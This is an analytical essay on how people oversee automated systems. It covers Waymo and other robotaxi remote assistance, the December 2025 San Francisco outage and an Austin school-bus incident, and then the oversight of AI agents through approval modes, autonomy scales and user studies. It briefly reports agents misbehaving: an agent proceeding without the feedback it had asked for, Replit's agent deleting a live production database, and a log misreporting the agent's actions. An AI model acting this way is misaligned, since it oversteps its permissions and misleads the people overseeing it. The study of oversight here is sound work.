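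The remote fallback-ready user is probably in the worst position, because they must also respond to evident failures but cannot feel a burst tyre from a desk. Unless the vehicle's sensors report the fault, the remote user may see only a picture that starts to drift.

Companies differ in what they show their remote staff. According to their replies to Markey, Motional gives its agents the exterior cameras and sensors but no view or sound from the cabin, while Zoox's staff can see and hear what the vehicle does and see its planned next actions. Some of Waymo's staff check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably requires a view of the cabin.

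### One query from start to finish

Waymo's reply to Markey describes a typical exchange:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request.
2. Waymo's software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The agent reviews the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
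5. If advice does arrive, the car checks it against current conditions and then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. In one of its examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

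Motional's cars typically stop before requesting help from a remote agent. The car sends its plan with the request, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Even after the agent responds, the car will not move if something is in the way.

A late answer does little harm if the vehicle can manage without it. Aurora designs its driverless lorries to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody responds, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). But at traffic lights that have lost power, Waymo's cars sometimes wait for a person to confirm that they may proceed, as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission.

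The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this could affect the car's automation level. A vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits is Level 4. If it just pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3. On his view, such a car depends on a remote person for part of its fallback, even if that person never touches the controls.

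### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. In their replies and follow-up answers to his office, they were more open about where the staff work and how long signals take to travel.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay | Remote driving |
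|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad | No |
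| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla is the exception in allowing remote driving. Its staff normally advise the car or change its path, but they may briefly drive it when everything else has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool with a similar purpose, which prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

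About 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the 3,000 include parked cars, which presumably send few queries. Rides are a better measure of workload. Waymo provided over 400,000 a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each agent on duty. At a hypothetical rate of one query per ride, an agent would receive a query about every 106 seconds.

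The fleet has grown since then. A November 2026 recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To keep February's ratio of agents to vehicles, Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty.

Around half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they must hold a driving licence valid there but don't need a US one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a US team, which responds to collisions and deals with police. Markey's office objects to the agents' lack of US licences and to the longer signal delay. The objection about licences seems stronger, because an agent who misreads an American road sign could send a car the wrong way. An extra 100 milliseconds matters little when the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and the car has to avoid collisions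 by itself.

Working hours also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. These staff do not have to watch for rare hazards all day, so vigilance research applies to them only loosely, but they can still misread a picture when tired. None of the companies gave Markey figures showing whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

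### Staffing as a queue

A remote assistance centre works much like a telephone call centre. How long a car waits depends on how many queries come in each hour (the arrival rate), how long a person spends on each one (the handling time) and how many people are on duty. The same arithmetic would apply to one person answering many software agents.

*queries answered per hour = people on duty × 3,600 ÷ handling time in seconds*

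The companies have not published their query rates or handling times, so this example uses invented figures for both. If each query takes 30 seconds, one person can answer 120 an hour and 70 people can answer 8,400. For a fleet of 3,000, that is 2.8 queries per vehicle per hour, or one about every 21 minutes.

Waiting times stay short until the staff are almost fully occupied. Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, assumes that queries arrive independently and that handling times vary at random. For 70 staff who take an average of 30 seconds per query, it gives an average wait of about one second when they are busy 90% of the time, about 17 seconds at 98%, and nearly 40 seconds at 99%. A manager looking at the average wait on an ordinary day could therefore have little warning that the centre was close to its limit.

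A city-wide event also breaks the assumption that cars need help independently of one another, because every car faces the same problem at once. If all 3,000 vehicles asked for help every five minutes, they would send 36,000 queries an hour, more than four times what 70 people can answer. Answering them all would take 300 people.

The backlog would not grow forever, since a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new queries. It would level off once about 700 cars were driving, because 700 cars asking every five minutes send 8,400 queries an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 2,300 cars, more than three-quarters of the fleet, would be standing still while they waited for or received an answer. Each query would take about 16 minutes from start to finish.

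This worst case assumes that no car can proceed without an answer. If cars can resolve most questions themselves, as Waymo says they do, many queries will leave the queue before an agent reaches them. Cars that can pull over while they wait would also cause much less disruption than cars that stop at a junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that a backlog formed.

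According to the timeline in Waymo's filing to the state commission, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for confirmation. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

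Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, nevertheless counted the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

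The timeline fits the queue model well, since the system coped for hours and then slowed sharply once requests passed a certain level. The numbers fit less well. Even if all 829 cars had been there at once and each had asked every five minutes, they would have sent about 9,900 queries an hour, only slightly more than the 8,400 in the example, and each query would have taken less than a minute. At 30 seconds per query, 70 people would have needed 50 minutes to answer one query for every dark signal the cars crossed that day.

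The real centre must therefore have been slower than the hypothetical one, at least for these queries. Agents may have needed more than 30 seconds to judge a dark, crowded junction, and only some may have been certified to answer this type of question. They also had to serve Waymo's other cities. The figure of 70 dates from two months after the outage. Waymo has not published enough information to determine which of these factors mattered most.

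Another possibility, which Smith suggested soon after the outage, is that companies may manage the queue itself badly. Pictures from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. Answering the oldest request first would not help if the car that sent it was stuck behind one whose request was still waiting. Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the trouble to the backlog, so lost connections are at most part of the explanation. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

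Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, so refusing new passengers did not immediately clear the streets.

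The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record every incident and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number of stops three weeks later.

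Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in queries about dead signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told city supervisors that a car with this information does not need to contact remote assistance at a dark light. This reduces the rate at which requests arrive, which is probably far more effective than hiring more staff. It also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually do without this check, but some of those crossings may have gone well because a person confirmed that the way was clear.

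### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can answer a vehicle's query promptly and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car sent the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

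Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake or ignored the law. The finding is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A missing licence looks unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the Waymo staff known to lack US licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection also looks an unlikely cause, because a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly change the view of a stationary bus.

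The case shows a limit to the car's ability to reject advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist. But the Austin car had requested help identifying what it was looking at, and it may have had no independent way to tell that the answer was wrong. The car had correctly stopped before the human's answer made the outcome worse.

Waymo generally says that its agents only advise and that the car decides whether to use the advice. In its reply to Markey, the company said it decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. It refused to describe incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, calling the details confidential business information. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the Austin case.

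Austin's school district counted at least 19 earlier cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to School Bus Fleet, and in December 2025, before the January incident, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Investigators have published details of a wrong remote answer in only this one case, so nobody outside the company can tell how often agents make such mistakes. Waymo could ask a second agent to confirm any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus, but this would add queries to the queue.

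### Should regulators fix a staffing ratio?

Lawmakers could respond to the San Francisco outage by requiring a minimum number of remote agents, such as one for every 20 cars on the road. The main advantage of this rule is that an inspector could check it by counting people and cars. It would also stop a company from cutting its reserve staff after a few quiet months. A more refined rule would need query rates and handling times, which the companies treat as secrets. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors even its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, according to SFCTA.

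But a ratio of agents to vehicles leaves out how often vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes to handle, which also determine the wait. Suppose one fleet sends one query per vehicle per hour and agents handle each in 30 seconds, while another sends six that take a minute each. The second fleet creates 12 times as much work per vehicle, yet the law would require the same number of agents per vehicle for both.

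Query rates also change as the software improves. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, but by 2026 that share had dropped to about 6%. A staffing ratio that suited either company a few years ago would probably be wrong now, and it would give them less reason to reduce queries. Queries could still surge even if the daily average falls. Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities keeps bringing its cars into situations they are not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

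A fixed ratio of staff to cars works worst during surges. In the invented example, answering 36,000 queries an hour would take one person for every ten cars, and nearly all of those people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo says it can raise staffing as demand grows. That is sensible if the extra people can start within minutes, but when supervisors asked how many staff it had added for surges, its representative could not give a number.

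Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more people or moves sessions to another centre. Taking cars out of service makes requests for help less frequent, so it can work even when no extra staff are available, provided the company acts before the cars get stuck.

Regulators could set a standard for response time instead of the number of staff. For example, they could require a company to answer 95% of blocking queries within 30 seconds, including in a simulated blackout. California already has a similar rule for phone calls. From July 2026, emergency crews must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reported. Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness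 During Crises* (2025).

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, approved in April 2026, set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants and require more reporting on immobilised vehicles. They also let the state limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A regulator could use that power to hold a fleet at its current size until the company passed a surge test.

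A response-time rule seems better than a fixed ratio, provided companies have to disclose the data behind it. Until they do, a ratio may be a reasonable stopgap. Neither rule would settle what a car should do while it waits for an answer. If every car could move out of the way by itself, a long queue would mostly inconvenience passengers. But a car that waits in a junction can block an ambulance, even if the company answers the other 95% of queries on time.

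## How the two duties carry over to AI agents

Someone using an AI agent can do other things until it asks a question, much as Waymo's remote staff do. They can also watch every step, as a Level 2 driver watches the road, or choose an arrangement that no car offers. Many products combine several of these options, and users can often switch between them during a task.

### Five ways to oversee an agent

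Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to move the shop's customer records into a new database.

The owner could watch each step live on the screen and interrupt if one looked wrong. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required close supervision on sensitive sites such as email and financial services, according to *Introducing Operator*. In a later product, ChatGPT agent, watch mode acted as a software version of driver monitoring by pausing the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI retired ChatGPT agent in July 2026, and its replacement asks before making bookings or payments, according to the software company Spur.

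Under per-action approval, the agent needs the owner's consent before each action of a given kind. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for consent by default before every file write and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

The owner could instead approve a plan. The agent might propose to copy the records, check the copy and delete the old database. The owner might tell it to keep the old database for a month. Once they agree, the agent carries out the steps without asking about each one.

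With escalation, the agent works alone until it or an automatic check stops the work to ask the owner a question. The agent might find two customer records with the same email address and ask whether to merge them. Or the owner could just inspect the new database when it is finished.

| Arrangement | Who has to notice a problem | What prompts the person | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Person | Nothing | No, it continues until the person interrupts |
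| Per-action approval | Person | A request before each action of a given kind | Yes, every time |
| Plan approval | Person, from the plan alone | The proposed plan | Yes, but only before it starts |
| Answering escalations | Agent or automatic check | A question about a specific problem | Usually |
| Reviewing finished work | Person | The finished result | No, it has already acted |

Agents that ask for help usually wait for an answer, but some stop waiting. ChatGPT agent could ask for feedback but in some cases went ahead without it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

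Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial use. Fifteen asked for approval while running, 16 let users limit the agent's access, for example to certain folders or networks, and 14 let users write rules for it. Limits and rules need no attention once the agent starts, so they can reduce the person's work under any of the five arrangements.

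An agent that can switch between arrangements creates the same risk as a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features. Claude Code users can change modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A status bar shows which mode is on, but a user who wrongly expects the agent to ask may stop watching it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

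### Why approving each action is a separate duty

Per-action approval resembles receptivity in that the person responds to a prompt, but the person has to find errors unaided, as a supervising driver does. A takeover request means that the system has detected a problem, while an approval prompt usually means only that the next action belongs to a certain category. In its default mode, Claude Code shows the same kind of prompt before a harmless command and before one that deletes the wrong folder.

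Approving an agent's actions is closest to inspecting items on a production line that stops for each one. The approver is told when to look, and the agent waits, so the approver can take ten minutes over one command. The job also differs from supervision, since a supervising driver has to choose when to look and must act before the car reaches the hazard.

The chain for this duty therefore differs from the two for driving:

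*share of harmful actions stopped = chance that the action triggers a prompt × chance that the person sees the error in it*

An invented example shows why the missing information matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. If it asks for approval every time, one prompt in 200 concerns a harmful action, and a person who spots 60% of the harmful actions stops three. Suppose instead that the agent escalates only 20 actions, including four of the harmful ones, so that one prompt in five concerns a harmful action. A person who catches 95% of those stops 3.8 on average, while the fifth harmful action goes ahead unreviewed. To do as well, a person reviewing all 1,000 actions would have to spot 76% of the harmful ones.

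The category of an action does carry some information. OpenAI had Operator ask before significant actions such as submitting an order or sending an email, so someone who sees such a prompt knows that a mistake would matter. If the agent in the example asked about only 50 actions, all of risky kinds, and all five errors were among them, one prompt in ten would involve an error. A well-chosen category thus improves approval by making it more like escalation. But a prompt to approve an email doesn't indicate that the email is going to the wrong customer.

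*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, attributes much of the confusion about human oversight to treating the human as having a single role. It distinguishes three roles that differ in authority, timescale and competence, and argues that an operator who cannot meet the conditions of the role should not count as oversight. To approve requests, an operator presumably needs time to read each one and enough knowledge to judge it. The shop owner may have the time but not understand a database command.

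### What the published scales ask of the person

*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) reports that most comparisons between automated vehicles and AI agents have focused on levels of autonomy. The most useful scale here is from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and is based on the user's role. The paper illustrates the scale with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

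| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share out the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which areas to explore |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords and a sign-off on the report's format |
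| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues use "approver" for a user whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. This role is much closer to receptivity than to approving every action, which they place at L1. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer could offer the same model at any of the five levels.

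*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels directly, from A.0 to A.5. At A.2 the person "must remain engaged" and be ready to take control at any time, which is supervision. At A.3 the agent does most tasks by itself but relies on the person's input for critical determinations. The definition omits who has to recognise that a determination is critical. If the agent does, the person's duty is receptivity, but if the person does, they have to keep watching, and their duty is much the same as at A.2.

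*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scheme that comes closest to the two driving duties, written for the oil company ExxonMobil. At level A3, "eyes on", people supervise the agent's steps. At level A4, "mind on", they set goals and constraints and stay available for exceptions and escalations, but do not oversee individual steps. The scheme grades what an agent is allowed to do, regardless of what it is capable of, and its designers expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

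Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, also took their levels from the SAE standard, for agents that manage and analyse data. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, did the same for a company's whole computer estate. Comparing the third level of each scale shows how little the number reveals:

| Scale | Third level | The person's job |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Conditional driving automation | Answer takeover requests and notice evident failures |
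| Feng and colleagues | User as consultant | Give expertise and preferences when consulted |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Intermediate autonomy | Provide input for critical determinations |
| Zheng and colleagues | Eyes on | Supervise, and approve actions that lack a means of reversal or mitigation |
| Luo and colleagues | Conditional autonomy | Supervise, and review plans and outcomes |
| Goujon | Conditional | Answer escalations from outside the system's permitted domain |

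The data-agent scale keeps SAE's word "conditional" but has people supervise, which SAE's Level 3 was designed to make unnecessary. An early chapter of Goujon has the human supervise at this level, but a later one has the system run "without continuous supervision". A manager who relies on the car analogy when buying a "Level 3" agent could therefore assign staff to the wrong job.

### Why an observer ranks above an approver

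In a car, having to watch the system is a sign of low automation. Feng and colleagues' scale instead puts the observer at the highest level, because it measures how much the agent involves its user. An approver still has decisions to make, while an observer has none and can't give the agent input or change its course except by shutting it down.

On the agent scale, the observer of an L5 agent doesn't have to watch it, because the agent runs the same whether or not anyone reads its logs. SAE's classification depends instead on who is responsible for detecting problems. If an L5 agent is so unreliable that someone has to read its logs all day, ready to switch it off, then by SAE's reasoning it is a Level 2 system.

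A person who can only switch an agent off also has less control than a driver, who can correct the steering and let the system carry on. The "human-on-the-loop" in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, has more options and can monitor, interrupt, override or reclaim control. The paper still calls this role "passive", which fits poorly because the person has to notice faults that trigger no alert.

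The reversed order can matter in practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to sort agents by risk and requires stricter controls at higher levels. This works if everyone takes "observer" to mean that the agent has almost no human check. A company that thinks it means a human is watching could feel reassured when it should be worried.

### Pausing as a safe stop

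Agents have a large advantage over cars because they can usually stop between two actions and wait overnight. A car at motorway speed cannot stop at once, and may end up stationary in a live lane. With an agent, the person does not need to take over within seconds, so most of the problems with takeover times disappear.

A pause is not always a safe stop, however. Suppose the shop's agent takes the website offline, moves half the records and then stops to ask about the duplicate email addresses. The shop cannot sell anything until the owner answers. Pausing the agent also may not stop what it has started, such as a rented server billed by the hour or a program that keeps sending emails.

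For this reason, Goujon compares SAE's safe stop to rollback (returning the system to an earlier stable state) rather than to a pause. An agent could also do its riskiest work in stages that each leave everything usable, so that it has somewhere safe to stop, as a car does when there is a hard shoulder. For example, it could keep the old database running until the new one is complete.

Fallback in software also rarely means that the person continues the task. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car must be able to drive it, but many people use agents for work they could not do themselves. If the agent stops halfway through the move, the shop owner can restore the old database, provided it still exists, or find someone who knows how to finish the job.

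### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback works only for reversible actions, and whether an action is reversible depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, from which engineers can restore earlier versions, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process, where nobody can restore chemicals that have already reacted. Even code changes are harder to undo if another program automatically puts each new version on a live website.

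In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work. Deleting a practice copy would have done little harm.

Under Goujon's proposed rule, a system may act autonomously only if it can reverse the action within five minutes, and it must escalate anything irreversible to people. The book is a conceptual design and reports no trials, so the five-minute limit is a target. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it needs someone to classify each action correctly. An agent may delete a file on the assumption that there is a backup, or treat sending an email as reversible when the only remedy is an apology.

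Reversibility also determines whether reviewing finished work is good enough. The shop owner who finds a badly formatted address list can ask for another. If the agent has already emailed every customer's address to every other customer, even a careful review comes too late. Someone watching live can also be too late, because a person cannot interrupt an action that takes a tenth of a second.

### Agents that act faster than people read

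A driver sees the road as the car travels along it, but someone watching an agent has to read what it is doing and can fall behind. If an agent takes an action every five seconds and its user needs 20 seconds to understand each one, then after ten minutes the agent has taken 120 actions and the user has read 30. The user is by then reading about an action from seven and a half minutes earlier, and the gap keeps growing.

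The user can catch up only by skimming, by sampling some of the actions or by making the agent wait. Making it wait means approving each action, which in this example would cut the agent's speed to a quarter or less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and that other AI systems help oversee the rest. People could then loosen the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

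Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a further reason to reduce prompts: approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Auto mode lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, make permission decisions while safeguards check actions before they run. This shifts much of the work of noticing problems from the user to software, as Level 3 automation does in a car.

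### Operating conditions that nobody has written down

A Level 3 user may stop watching only because the car detects when it is about to leave its operating conditions. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) explains why defining such conditions matters outside driving too. Without them, a system would have to be autonomous across an entire field to qualify for a level, not just in the part it handles well.

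Agents seldom have an equivalent description of which tasks they can do reliably. The limits that users set on folders and networks only restrict where an agent can do damage. With the same permissions, an agent may move databases well in a common format but badly in an obscure one. Wang and colleagues add that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge as the agent works.

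Two proposals aim to close this gap. Goujon uses the domain of a written policy as the operating conditions, so no agent acts where no policy applies. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate. Both ideas are easier to apply to a narrow business process than to a general-purpose agent.

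Until agents come with stated operating conditions, an agent that is supposed to ask for help when it needs it offers less than a Level 3 car does. It may ask at the right moments, but without a defined boundary no one can test whether it asks too late. SAE also has the manufacturer assign the level, whereas an agent's user can often switch from watching the agent to answering its requests without knowing whether the agent is ready for that.

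### What counts as an evident failure in software

The user of a Level 3 car can notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, because they feel the car pull. An AI agent's user has no such direct contact with most of the systems the agent uses.

The closest software equivalent is probably trouble on the user's own computer. If an agent starts so many programs that the laptop freezes and its fan roars, someone reading a book beside it will notice. Other failures are just as dramatic but reach somebody else:

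- An agent rents 200 cloud computers at $3 an hour each on a Friday evening and forgets to release them. By 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later, they have cost $37,800. The first person to find out may be whoever pays the company's bills, and only when the invoice arrives.
- An agent changes a setting and the shop's website goes down. Customers notice within minutes, and an engineer on call may get an automatic alert. The owner who started the agent may hear about it from an angry email.

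Whether a software failure is evident therefore depends on which person we mean, which is rarely an issue in a car, and on what alerts someone has set up. A spending alert makes the runaway bill an announced failure, although the announcement comes from the cloud provider rather than the agent.

Even a person who notices the failure may not connect it with the agent. A driver knows which car has the burst tyre, but any of several agents, a colleague or a faulty cable could have taken a website down. The problem is worse when one agent delegates work to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that whoever operates the layer coordinating the agents should maintain coherent oversight across the chain. That operator is the best candidate for the duty to notice, because they can at least see which agents were running.

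Many failures never become evident. Luo and colleagues point out that errors in data work can spread silently from stage to stage and grow along the way. The shop owner could set up phone alerts for when spending jumps or the website stops responding, and leave the agent alone with more confidence. But neither alert would go off if the agent moved every record successfully but attached the wrong address to each customer.

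## How well people watch an agent at work

Someone watching the shop's agent move the records might notice it attaching the wrong address to each customer. Watching live like this is the closest software equivalent to a Level 2 driver's supervision, because nothing prompts the person to look.

### What the watcher sees

A user can usually follow an agent's work in a scrolling log, a live view of its browser or a summary. Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing a web-browsing agent, offers all three. Its log lists the plan and each action, a second panel shows the web page as the agent clicks through it, and the user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary.

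An agent's log, browser view and summary can each mislead the person watching. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used Magentic-UI to order food. The participant believed the log's report that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The browser view was right here, but it shows only the page the agent has open, and it can change faster than a person can follow. A summary is the quickest to read but may leave out the step that went wrong.

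Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight. Besides monitoring agents in real time, the developers set controls in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards.

### From a line in the log to a stopped agent

Suppose a line in the log shows that the shop's agent is matching addresses to customers by row number instead of customer number. To prevent the damage, the owner has to:

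1. be looking at the log when the line appears;
2. understand what it means;
3. realise that the two lists may be in different orders;
4. decide that the risk is worth an interruption;
5. stop the agent before it overwrites the records;
6. correct the mistake, or explain it to the agent.

A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, having control over it and intervening in time. The shop owner may have a clear view and a stop button but still fail at the second or third step because they don't know what the system can do.

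In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured where people fail by giving 36 participants short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a planted defect. The table tracks the 71 cases with usable results.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
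| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Most failures happened early, when people ran checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Five people saw the evidence but misread it. Confidence was a poor guide to whether a defect had been fixed, because in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases the participant rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

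These people were mostly checking code the agent had already written, and could take as long as they liked. Someone watching a running agent has less time at each step and would probably do worse. The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to live watching. They studied "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on another eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent alongside its written plan. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

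| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Overseers did better on ten of the 16 types of manipulation, the same on four and worse on two. Only about 11 people faced each type in each condition, so the percentages for individual types are rough.

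Good watching accounts for only part of the improvement. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because, of the six agents they tested, it had avoided the most manipulations. Overseers also quickly abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never identified.

People overseeing the agent noticed less than people working alone. Asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when overseeing and 59% when doing the task themselves. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked and ignored the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the plan and the browser, often missing actions as the screen changed, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

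In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people oversee agents on the live web using four strategies. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that still occurred. A shop owner using an agent may therefore gain more from ruling out bad steps beforehand than from watching for them.

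### Agents turned against their users

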